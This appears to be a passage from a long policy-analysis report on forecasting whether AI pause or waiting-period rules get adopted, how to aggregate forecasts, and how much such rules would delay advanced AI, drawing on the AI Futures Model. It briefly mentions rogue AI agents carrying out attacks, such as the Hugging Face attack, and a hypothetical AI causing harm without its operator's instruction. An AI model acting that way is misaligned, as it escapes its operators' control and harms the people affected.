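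All the delay questions in the set above are conditional, and so are the two about the grant. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that language models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists he spoke to in November thought the models had improved but still trailed the best superforecasters. Nobody has a reliable measure of the gap until the institute finishes its new test.

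Some researchers have begun to test how well language models forecast AI policy. For *GPS-Bench*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) collected 1,233 policy documents and gave models only the evidence available before each decision. The models had to predict whether a measure would pass, whom it would affect, and whether it would help or harm them. A model trained on earlier cases was best at predicting help or harm, and simulating each lobby or company as a separate AI agent did not beat it. Le and colleagues warn that because passage rates differ between jurisdictions, a model can look skilled merely by learning which legislatures pass most of their bills. They therefore compare its predictions with a simple baseline for each jurisdiction.

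Language models, like people, tend to underestimate AI. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters this summer gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2026, and AI solved one in September. Metaculus may encourage this error by telling its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sound for questions about Congress but poor for questions about AI research.

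The funder can therefore divide the work. Superforecasters and people who know Congress should estimate the chance of adoption, AI specialists should estimate the arrival dates, and simulation models can help estimate the enforced delay. Language models are cheap enough that the funder can also ask them every question, then reword it slightly to see whether the answer changes. Karkar and Chopra (2025) found in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* that models' forecasting ability depends heavily on what people ask and how.

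### Five answers, four results

The funder has to combine the forecasters' answers. Suppose five forecasters put the chance that an international halt takes effect by the deadline at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 10%.

The **arithmetic mean** is the sum of the five probabilities divided by five, or 14.6% ÷ 5 = 2.9%. The person who said 10% contributes two of those 2.9 percentage points. The mean is the right choice if the funder thinks that one of the five is correct but has no idea which.

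**The median** is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, which here is 1%. It would still be 1% if the highest answer were 90%. Metaculus uses the median to combine forecasts on yes-or-no questions. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual.

**Geometric mean of odds.** A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so the five probabilities become odds of roughly 0.0010, 0.0050, 0.0101, 0.0309 and 0.1111. The fifth root of their product is 0.0112, which converts back to a probability of 0.0112 ÷ 1.0112 = 1.1%. This method measures disagreement in ratios, so the step from 0.1% to 1% counts for about as much as the step from 1% to 10%.

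**Extremising** raises the combined odds to a power greater than one, which moves the probability away from 50%. With a power of 1.5, the odds fall from 0.0112 to 0.0012, and the estimate becomes 0.12%. The argument for this is that each forecaster may hold a different piece of evidence. If five people have each found a separate reason to think a treaty unlikely, their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's. If they have all read the same newspaper article, their combined evidence is no stronger, and extremising produces false confidence.

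The same five opinions thus yield estimates from 0.12% to 2.9%, a 25-fold range around the median of 1%. If the halt would cause a net delay of five years, its expected delay ranges from about two days to 53 days.

To calculate a cost per month of delay, the mean of the forecasters' answers is a sensible main figure, because expected delay is an average and the funder usually cannot tell which forecaster is right. The funder should also report the median, to show how much the mean depends on one or two high answers. Extremising requires an exponent that has worked on similar questions, and nobody has a set of resolved questions about pause laws from which to estimate one.

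The funder should calculate each forecaster's uplift before combining the results. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a law at 1%, 2% and 6% without the grant, and at 3%, 2.5% and 6.5%, respectively, with it. The medians are 2% and 3%, which suggests an uplift of one percentage point, but this subtracts the second forecaster's "without" from the first forecaster's "with". The individual uplifts are 2, 0.5 and 0.5 points, so their median is 0.5, and using that figure would double the cost per month of delay. The arithmetic mean gives an uplift of one point in either order.

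### Copies of one model

A hundred runs of one language model are not equivalent to a panel of a hundred forecasters, because the runs differ only a little. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) ran one model about 30 times on each of 15 Metaculus questions and looked for the factual points on which its answers disagreed. The differences came from random variation in the model's output and from the web pages each run found. When they compared twelve runs per question, the number of distinct disagreements seemed to level off at about five.

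Averaging many runs removes random variation but leaves any mistake that all the runs share. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r*, together they are worth

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasters. For a hundred runs with a correlation of 0.9, this comes to 100 ÷ 90.1, or about 1.1. Five forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7, so they add more than the hundred copies do. These correlations are invented, and a funder could estimate real ones only from questions with known outcomes.

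Using AI forecasters from different companies may not help much, since these companies usually build on the same few general models. Telling one model to play a senator, a lobbyist and an economist doesn't help either. Le and colleagues cite research showing that the opinions of such characters converge too much. Adding weak forecasters also does harm. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, while the ten best bots nearly tied with them.

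### Motives and safeguards

A campaigner who wants a grant has reason to overstate its uplift, either by raising her estimate of the chance of success with the money or by lowering her estimate without it. An opponent of regulation has reason to call the law hopeless or to predict that it would only help China. Employees of AI companies may know the most about the baseline date, but an early date can help their employer raise money, and a late one can help it ward off regulation. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

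The way the funder combines the answers determines whose exaggeration pays. The table changes one of the five earlier answers at a time.

| Method | Original answers | Campaigner says 30% instead of 10% | Opponent says 0.001% instead of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.1% | 1.4% | 0.44% |
| Extremised, power of 1.5 | 0.12% | 0.18% | 0.03% |

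A campaigner can more than double the arithmetic mean, while an opponent can barely change it. The opponent has more influence on the geometric mean of odds, where an answer of exactly 0% would reduce the estimate to zero. One person cannot shift the median in this example, but a campaign that fills three of the five seats can set it to any value.

Motives also affect which forecasts people believe. Alexander supports a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, and he asked two AI systems how likely a treaty with cryptographic checks on data centres was. FutureSearch's system answered 1% and Preseen's 2.2%. He decided that such systems are not good at this kind of question, and admitted that he was rejecting them the first time they seriously challenged his views. He may be right, since AI specialists have often beaten superforecasters on AI. But a funder who accepts the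 systems' forecasts only when they are high learns nothing from them.

The sellers of forecasts have interests too. Good Judgment profits if human superforecasters stay ahead of bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with Preseen. Neither interest makes the reported facts wrong, but a funder should not let a vendor choose how its product is tested.

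Several safeguards are available, and each has a price.

| Safeguard | Problem it reduces | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners and opponents supply evidence, but only people with no stake give probabilities | Shaded answers | The panel hears private knowledge, such as a wavering senator's intentions, only second-hand |
| The funder fixes the panel and the method of combining answers before she sees any forecast | Picking the convenient result | No money, but she cannot drop a forecaster whose answer looks foolish |
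| Forecasters answer privately, exchange reasons, then answer privately again | Deference to the most confident person | Roughly twice the panel's time |
| Each underlying language model gets one vote | Copies that outvote everyone else | About $144 for six questions to three systems at $8 each |
| The funder publishes each group's answers separately | An average that hides a split between experts and superforecasters | She has no single figure to quote |
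| Forecasters earn prizes for accuracy on related questions that resolve soon | Careless or strategic answers | Prize money, and months of waiting |

Language models' answers also need checking for contradictions, because *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found that irrelevant details in a question can make models' probabilities much less consistent with one another.

A funder should decide how many of these safeguards to buy based on the size of the grant. A $30,000 superforecaster panel would take about 3% of a $900,000 grant but 60% of a $50,000 one. For the smaller grant, she could start with three language models and a few disinterested specialists, then pay for the panel only if some of their answers supported making the grant and others did not.

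## Estimating the chance that a budget gets a measure adopted

The uplift from the $900,000 grant is the chance that the waiting period is in force by the deadline with the grant, minus the chance without it. Campaigners tend to quote only the chance with the grant, which can be high for reasons unrelated to their campaign. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) expects California to give itself some power to shut down dangerous AI models "even without further intervention". He therefore gives that measure only medium priority, although it is one of the most likely to pass.

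Suppose a campaign would multiply any measure's odds of adoption by 1.5. It would raise a 2% chance to 3%, a 50% chance to 60%, and a 95% chance to 96.6%, which are gains of about 1, 10 and 1.6 percentage points. A funder who picked the measure most likely to be adopted would pick the one at 95%, but spending the same money on the one at 50% would raise its chance of adoption by about six times as much.

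### Starting from a base rate

The base rate, which is the share of comparable attempts that succeeded, gives a forecaster a starting point to adjust. It helps because forecasters who consider one bill tend to think about its sponsors and opponents and forget how rarely bills pass.

For federal lobbying, the best source is Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They drew 98 issues at random from those on which anyone lobbied the federal government, and followed each for four years. Policy changed on more issues after four years than after two, but the success rate stayed below 50%, according to a review by the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank. If exactly half the issues had changed, at a steady rate, the chance of a change in the eleven months from February to December 2027 would be

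1 − 0.5^(11/48) ≈ 15%.

That is an upper bound on the chance of a change of any kind, and a specific 60-day rule is less likely. A forecaster who starts the waiting period at 10% is therefore assuming that Congress will give AI far more attention than it gives an average lobbying issue. She may be right, but she should state the assumption.

The random sample matters because the precedents that come to mind are mostly successes. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's pacing proposals noted that Congress took about eight months to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the Enron scandal and about 15 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act after the financial crisis. Neither figure helps estimate how often a scandal leads to a law, because both come from cases where Congress passed one. Similarly, people remember that biologists suspended some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, but not the moratoria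 that nobody joined. A base rate for ballot initiatives is too high if it leaves out the ones that never gathered enough signatures.

A forecaster estimating the chance of an international halt may find that no comparable attempt has succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives a probability of (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* attempts. No successes in 20 attempts gives 4.5%, and none in 200 gives 0.5%. The result depends almost entirely on how many failures she counts, so she should report a range.

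California has two close precedents. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, submit to yearly outside audits and be able to shut them down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents. A forecaster would count one success in two attempts if success means that an AI safety bill became law, but none if it means that campaigners got the stronger rules they first wanted.

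### Splitting the path into steps

A base rate covers the whole path from campaign to law. Splitting the path into steps shows where the money could make a difference. The figures below are invented, and each applies only if all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Without the grant | With $900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda: congressional leaders make the speed of AI development a priority | 50% | 60% |
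| Sponsor: members of both parties introduce a bill with the 60-day rule | 80% | 90% |
| Passage: both chambers pass it and the president signs | 30% | 33% |
| Courts: the statute is in force at the deadline and no judge has blocked it | 85% | 85% |
| All four steps | 10.2% | 15.1% |

The uplift is 4.9 points, close to the five points in the first example. Most of it comes from the first two steps. If the briefings put the subject on the agenda and attract sponsors but change no votes, the chance of passage stays at 30% and the uplift falls to 3.6 points.

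The 85% for the courts step applies only if the statute itself sets the 60 days. According to the AI Futures Project's reader, if the law leaves the rule to an agency, the agency needs money and staff, then usually spends 12 to 24 months drafting the rule and answering public comments, after which companies can sue. He estimated that the whole process, from the start of the campaign to an enforceable rule, would take four to six years. Such a statute would almost certainly miss a deadline at the end of 2027.

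Enforcement could be a fifth step. If auditors had a 60% chance of confirming that every company obeys, whether or not the grant is made, the total would be 6.1% without the grant and 9.1% with it, an uplift of 3 points. The funder should include this step only if her estimate of the delay assumes full obedience. The 1.8-month estimate in the earlier example already includes a 40% chance that companies evade the rule, so adding the step would count evasion twice.

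### Three ways to get the chain wrong

The commonest mistake is to estimate each step separately, as if the others had no bearing on it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the public becomes alarmed about AI in 2027. If it does, each of four steps has an 80% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 30% chance. Before anyone knows which will happen, each step has a 40% chance, and multiplying the four gives 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. The true chance is

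0.2 × 0.8⁴ + 0.8 × 0.3⁴ = 8.8%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps understates the overall probability of adoption by a factor of more than three, because the alarm that gets a bill onto the agenda also helps it to pass. A quick check is to ask the forecaster for the overall probability as well as the steps. If her direct estimate differs from the product, she should work out which she believes.

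The opposite error occurs when the steps don't all refer to the same text. A forecaster may estimate the chance that a strict 60-day rule finds a sponsor, then the chance that Congress passes any version of it, including one with so many exemptions that it delays nothing. Weak bills are easier to pass, as SB 53 showed, so multiplying the two estimates overstates the strict rule's chance of adoption.

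Leaving out alternative routes is also misleading. Congress could attach the waiting period to its annual defence bill, without a separate bill or sponsor. Suppose there is a 5% chance of this whenever the main route fails. The chance of adoption without the grant then rises from 10.2% to 14.7%. If the briefings also raise that 5% to 8%, the grant's uplift is 7.2 percentage points. A forecaster who looked only at the main route would miss almost a third of that uplift.

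A campaign can also be less useful if the measure might be adopted by another route. If states would impose an equivalent wait in 40% of the cases where Congress does not, a federal law would sometimes only replace a state one. A campaign that raises the chance of a federal law by 4.9 points would then raise the chance of having either law by 4.9 × 0.6, or about 3 points.

### Repeating the estimate at three budgets

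To see how the chance of adoption changes with the budget, the funder asks forecasters to repeat the whole chain of estimates for a smaller and a larger sum. Two forecasters who agree about $900,000 can disagree about other budgets, as in this invented example.

| Extra budget | Forecaster A: chance in force | A: points per extra $100,000 | Forecaster B: chance in force | B: points per extra $100,000 |
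|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10.2% | | 10.2% | |
| $300,000 | 12.7% | 0.83 | 10.4% | 0.07 |
| $900,000 | 15.1% | 0.40 | 15.1% | 0.78 |
| $2.7 million | 17.5% | 0.13 | 16.4% | 0.07 |

Forecaster A expects diminishing returns because Organisation A will brief the most receptive offices first. Forecaster B expects a threshold, because she thinks a campaign achieves almost nothing until it can cover all the relevant committees and gains little from more staff after that. A donor with $300,000 should be much more willing to give if A is right. If B is right, the donor should first find out whether others will supply the remaining $600,000.

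FutureSearch's forecasts for PauseAI US have the first shape, because each additional dollar spent gathering signatures achieves less. The Progressive Policy Institute's reading of the 98-issue study fits the second, because it concludes that entering a lobbying fight is expensive.

Some campaigners claim a sharp threshold for success. In *We’re Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (2026), Ben AI Safety says that a law capping recursive self-improvement is likely if Californians make that many calls to their state representatives. His schedule rises from 50 calls on 1 December to the full number by 1 May 2027. He takes the figure from an online model of messaging campaigns and a state population of about 40 million, which works out to one call for every 1,700 residents. The chance of passage must rise more gradually than this, since legislators don't change their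 minds at an exact number of calls. The post also gives no probability that the law would pass without any calls, so readers can't calculate how much the calls would add. A useful forecast would give the chance of the law at zero, 5,000 and 23,552 calls.

### How far money moves policy

The 98-issue study found no correlation between what a side spent and whether it won, according to the university magazine UNC Endeavors. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional aides between 1999 and 2002 and examined 20,000 lobbying reports covering 2,221 major players.

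A campaign could still do worse with no money. Both sides of an issue often have large resources, and their spending may cancel out. A group may also spend most when it expects to lose, which would hide any benefit from the spending. In an article on lobbying rules, Hojnacki, Berry and two colleagues, three of whom worked on the study, add that business interests can get what they want when nobody opposes them or when their opponents lack the resources to contest every issue. Spending on a pause campaign is therefore likely to help least where AI companies are already lobbying hard against it.

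Other research finds that powerful groups do get their way. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page recorded the positions of 30 top interest groups and ten top industries on more than 2,000 policy questions. Those positions predicted outcomes substantially better than public opinion did, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014). But their study measured what powerful groups wanted, and spending $900,000 would not make a small non-profit one of those groups. A survey of nearly 800 lobbyists on 77 issues suggests a link between the two results. Democratic Audit's *For lobbyists, money doesn't buy policy* (2013) reports that money alone did not make an organisation more successful, but that richer organisations used certain tactics more, and some of those tactics were associated with success. It does not claim that the tactics caused the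 success.

Experiments can separate cause from correlation. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures to test whether lobbyists' policy expertise changes the positions legislators take in public. They found no evidence that it does. This is the closest research to Organisation A's briefings, and the result is discouraging. However, the experiments did not test whether lobbyists can get a subject onto the agenda or supply the text of a bill, and members of Congress may react differently from state legislators. Evidence on whole bills is scarcer because few legislatures publish which groups lobbied on each one. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) uses records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which do.

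A forecaster who takes this research seriously would remove the grant's effect on passage and might halve its effects on the agenda and on sponsors. The estimated chance of adoption with the grant becomes 0.55 × 0.85 × 0.30 × 0.85, or 11.9%. The grant then adds 1.7 percentage points, about a third of the increase first estimated.

Campaigners have better data on the early steps than on a measure's adoption. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, describes a year of running ControlAI's work in Canada almost alone. He gave more than 200 briefings and personally briefed over 135 lawmakers, and more than 40 Canadian parliamentarians now publicly support the group's statement. If he had briefed all these supporters, his success rate would be roughly 30%. Some might have signed without a briefing, though, and signing doesn't commit them to vote for a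 law. FutureSearch's forecasts for PauseAI US also concern signatures. A funder who used these forecasts to estimate the cost of raising the chance of legislation by one percentage point would leave out the hardest steps.

One argument for expecting more from advocacy is that there is so little of it. Dickens, in a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, cites an estimate that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. If advocacy has diminishing returns, the most cost-effective opportunities are still open to the next donor, but if it only works above a certain scale, every campaign could be too small to achieve much. Dickens also treats SB 1047's narrow failure as a sign that success is not far off. He accepts that advocacy can backfire, so forecasters should be free to give a measure a lower chance of adoption with the grant than without it.

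### Which routes can pay off in time

Jurkovic's November essay ranks the routes by speed. He expects AI to accelerate AI research dramatically in 2027, and his median date for superintelligence without any slowdown is about early 2028. His main evidence is a report on Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. He argues that if the leading company has not solved alignment by the time AI drives its research, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or aggressive pacing within the next 6 to 12 months. He thinks most people in non-technical AI safety roles are working on plans that will produce results too late. He would have them press companies directly or lobby California, and he does not list a treaty among the routes. He thinks Congress and the White House are worth lobbying only if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack occurs within six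 months.

The argument depends heavily on forecasts that have changed quickly. In a February note on an older post, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic put his median for artificial general intelligence at the end of 2029. By 17 November, he had moved it to the end of 2027. Even if his current forecasts are right, a median of early 2028 for superintelligence leaves about a 50% chance that it arrives later, when slower campaigns could still matter.

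Suppose a fast campaign raises the chance of adoption by 1.5 percentage points regardless of when the milestone arrives. A slow campaign has no effect if the milestone arrives before 2028, but raises the chance by 5 points if it arrives later. With a 60% chance of early arrival, the slow campaign is better, averaging 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. The fast campaign is better only if the chance of early arrival exceeds 70%. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues more generally that strategies that take a long time to produce results are most valuable if AI takes longer to arrive.

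**Companies.** Companies are the fastest route because a chief executive can adopt a measure without a legislative vote. A campaign can claim credit only for what it adds to the steps they would take anyway, and this baseline is hardest to judge for companies. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei and Sam Altman both agreed in September that AI development should slow down. Some Anthropic employees have asked whether the company should stop training better frontier models even if its rivals carry on. Amodei rejected the idea and urged them to stop listening to outside activists, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

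Campaigners could ask a company to promise to pause if others do, but Irving doubts that this is strictly easier to win than a unilateral pause. The company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do, whereas it can define a unilateral pause to suit its existing teams. For a voluntary measure, the estimate must also include the probability that the company keeps its promise until the milestone.

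**California.** Jurkovic counts only 15 full-time staff working on AI safety legislation in the state. The baseline there has changed quickly. In September, neither candidate for governor would commit to firm AI safety policies (CalMatters, *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines*, 2026). On 18 November, a report commissioned by Newsom recommended giving the state authority to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The next day the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said he would work with the legislature from January to implement it. A funder who compared a September forecast without her grant to a December forecast with it would count the effect of Becerra's change of position as an effect of her grant.

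Moses explains that Californian bills usually take effect the following January. A bill passed in the summer of 2027 would come into force on 1 January 2028, just after the deadline in the question set. To take effect sooner, a measure would need an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote, or a budget bill, an executive order or emergency powers. A forecaster should estimate each of these alternative routes. The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force is also targeting California's laws, which lowers the chance that a measure survives in court. Implementation takes further time. The state's criteria for approving voluntary auditors are not due until May 2027, and a year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) was still examining the choices California faced in implementing it.

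Hashim and colleagues agree with Jurkovic that states offer the best chance of fast action, but they put the odds of Congress passing legislation "far from zero". They cite two new bills, the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, and the growing number of members who want to ban recursive self-improvement. They also quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who thinks people underestimate how quickly Congress can move and calls relying on persuading companies "a terrible plan". The AI Futures Project's readers also disagreed about how quickly Congress can move. One responded to the estimate of four to six years by noting that bills went from draft to signature in days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the Covid pandemic.

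Congress may pass an AI bill without passing a waiting period. ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, thinks a bipartisan AI safety bill could pass in the next session, but notes that most proposals are more modest than pacing or pausing. The wording of these proposals is still open, so a campaign might change what a bill does without changing its chance of passing. For example, some draft conditions would license only for-profit companies as outside evaluators, which would exclude a non-profit such as METR. The graded bands of delay can capture such effects, which a single probability of adoption would miss.

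A treaty to halt AI development needs at least two governments to agree, and a forecaster cannot treat their decisions as independent, since neither is likely to sign without the other. One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposals noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had on-site inspections of nuclear weapons only from 1988, after decades of negotiation. Success within a year therefore looks very unlikely. But Lifland believes that making the risks very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and that this probably requires an international agreement. If he is right, a rule that excludes measures taking more than 12 months to adopt probably excludes the only sufficient one. Instead of applying such a rule, a funder can multiply the tiny increase in the chance of a treaty by the long delay to AI it would bring, and compare the result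 with that of other measures.

### How an incident could change the odds

Jurkovic's condition for lobbying Congress is an example of a more general method. The forecaster estimates the uplift with and without a major incident, then weights the two by the chance of one. With invented figures for the waiting period, the sum might look like this:

| | Probability | In force without the grant | In force with the grant | Uplift |
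|---|---|---|---|---|
| No major incident | 85% | 5% | 7% | 2 points |
| Major incident | 15% | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Average | | 10.3% | 15.0% | 4.7 points |

Nearly two-thirds of the uplift comes from the row for the unlikely scenario, and preparation would be the reason. Ethanelasky wants an ambitious text ready in case an incident creates the will to pass it. A campaign that had already written the text and briefed the members could use the alarm to get this particular rule adopted.

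An incident can also make a campaign redundant. If it alarmed Congress so much that the rule had a 90% chance of passing without the grant and 92% with it, the overall chance without the grant would rise to 17.8%, but the uplift would fall to 2 points. The funder should therefore ask for both probabilities in the incident row, because she can't work out what her money would add from a forecast that an incident "would make a pause much more likely".

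The Hugging Face attack offers a little evidence. It raised concern in Washington, but the House Speaker still warned against sharp curbs (AFP, *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead*, 2026). California went further when Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to prepare recommendations on outside auditors and shutdown powers, which led to the November report. Hashim and colleagues quote the election forecaster Nate Silver, who predicts with medium confidence that one major AI disruption to banking, aviation or a similar system would shift opinion very rapidly.

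Forecasts are comparable only if the question defines the incident. "Ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack" fails the clairvoyance test because nobody has agreed on a unit of severity. A better wording is "an event before 1 May 2027 in which, according to a US federal agency, an AI system acting without its operator's instruction caused at least one death or $1 billion in direct losses". The date matters too, because a law takes time to pass. At the pace of Sarbanes-Oxley, an incident would have to occur by the end of April 2027 to produce a law by 31 December 2027. At the pace of Dodd-Frank, it would have had to occur by the end of September 2026.

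## Estimating how long an enforced measure delays advanced AI

Getting a waiting period adopted achieves little if it hardly slows AI down. The next quantity to estimate is therefore the enforced delay, meaning how much later the milestone arrives if every covered company obeys. Larsen and Dean (2026) note in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a rule can slow AI development in only two ways. It can reduce an input, such as training compute, compute for experiments, or human or AI labour, or it can make companies use their inputs less efficiently. The delay depends on how heavily progress relies on the input the rule restricts.

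### Why a 60-day wait is not a 60-day delay

During a waiting period, researchers keep working with the previous model, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given them, which may be small. However, this loss recurs with every new model, and each delayed model further delays its successor. The total delay can therefore be shorter or longer than 60 days.

Suppose, using invented figures, that developing each new model takes as much research as a human team without AI help does in six months. Model 1 lets the company work 1.5 times as fast as that team, and later models help more. The rule requires a two-month wait for each model, and model 1's wait is already over.

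| Model | Research speed with it | Finished without the rule | Finished with the rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | month 0 | month 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2× | month 4 | month 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3× | month 7 | month 7.5 | 0.5 months |
| 4 | 6× | month 9 | month 10.2 | 1.2 months |
| 5 | 12× | month 10 | month 12.2 | 2.2 months |
| 6 | | month 10.5 | month 13.2 | 2.7 months |

The rule makes the company keep using model 1 for two months after it finishes model 2. In that time it does half the research for model 3, and it does the other half in six weeks with model 2, so model 3 is only two weeks late. By model 5 the delay is longer than the two-month wait, because the company is using a model far weaker than its best one. If AI didn't help researchers at all, the rule would cause no delay.

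The delay also depends on when the waiting period starts and whether training can continue during it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting the wait when a company files a fingerprint of a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with an auditor, and letting the company keep training in the meantime. If the company files checkpoints often, its researchers always have a model about as old as the waiting period, whereas they might have to use a much older one if the wait started only when training ended. annawang rejects a stricter rule that would also forbid training the next checkpoint until the wait is over, because companies would submit fewer checkpoints for testing and better algorithms would accumulate unused.

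### How the AI Futures Model works

Most published estimates of these delays come from the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released around the start of 2026. The model simulates progress at a leading AI company and works in five steps.

1. The company has compute for training, compute for experiments, human researchers, and AI systems that do part of the work.
2. Human and AI coders set up experiments. The supply of compute limits how many they can run.
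3. "Research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much the company gains from each one.
4. The experiments and the taste together make up the research effort, which improves software efficiency, the capability that a company gets from each unit of compute. Software efficiency grows at a rate equal to research effort divided by difficulty, and difficulty rises as researchers use up the easy ideas.
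5. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives "effective compute", which determines how well the company's AI codes and how good its research taste is. Those abilities return to steps 2 and 3.

This loop can speed up or slow down. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much effort as the one before. If every doubling also doubles the effort that AI supplies, the next doubling takes 1.5 ÷ 2, or 75%, as long. Doublings that start at four months then take 3 months, 2.25 months and so on, even if the company buys no more chips. If every doubling raises the effort by only 20%, the next one takes 25% longer, and progress slows until more compute arrives. Forecasters call the accelerating case a software-only takeoff, or a software-only singularity.

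The model's milestones follow the loop, starting with the Automated Coder. The Superhuman AI Researcher comes next, when AI also matches the best human researcher's taste, which completes the automation of AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as leading human specialists at almost every kind of mental work. Superintelligence is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional.

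The project initially estimated the date of the Automated Coder by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. They prefer the speed-up, and extrapolate how far it exceeds 1. For example, if programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work 2, 3 and 5 times as fast after 6, 12 and 18 months.

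Different policies affect different steps. Under a waiting period, steps 2 and 3 use the abilities of an older model. A cap on research compute reduces the experiments and AI labour in steps 1 and 2, and the training compute in step 5. Postponing one training run affects only step 5 at first, and the company's research continues.

Data determine only some of the model's settings, and its builders guessed the rest. The predicted date of superintelligence is very sensitive to their guess about how much research skill AI gains with each doubling of effective compute. With Lifland's original settings, 26% of simulated runs went from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. A waiting period has the most effect in the fast runs, so any single figure for its effect averages over very different outcomes.

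AI has also sped up progress more than the model predicted. Lifland and colleagues worked out from METR's November report on Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive settings had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

### The modelled delays

The table gives the main results for single measures.

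| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| Wait of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
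| Wait of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| Cap of 15% on compute for capability research | Intelligence explosion | about a year | Larsen and Dean |

The two sets of results for waiting periods are consistent once the milestones are put in order. If Lifland's lower figure is for the shorter wait, a 60-day wait delays full automation of AI research by about 2 months, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 months, and superintelligence by just over 4 months. The delay builds up over successive models, as in the invented example.

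Longer waits seem to add less delay per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's results, the first 14 days of waiting add 37 days of delay, or 2.6 per day, and the next 46 add 89, or 1.9 per day. A likely reason is that a longer wait slows the whole loop, so new models are less far ahead of old ones and a company loses less by waiting for them.

These figures also rest on assumptions that favor the rule. The version that Lifland simulated covers every small improvement to a model and starts in January 2027, sooner than Congress could plausibly pass it. The result for 14 days assumes that companies keep waiting throughout the takeoff. Even so, the delays are much shorter than Amodei hopes for. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not provide that much time.

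Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, but calculating the cost per month of delay requires the mean. If four equally likely runs gave delays of 0, 1, 3 and 12 months, the median would be 2 months and the mean 4. A funder should therefore ask modellers for the mean or the whole distribution.

### Caps on compute and the nine-month rule

In July, the AI Futures Project modelled its compute shares (70% for customers, 25% for safety research) and its nine-month wait before companies use a new model for AI research. It assumed that the shares would apply once companies reach the Automated Coder. It also assumed that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so a company in effect keeps 10% for capability research.

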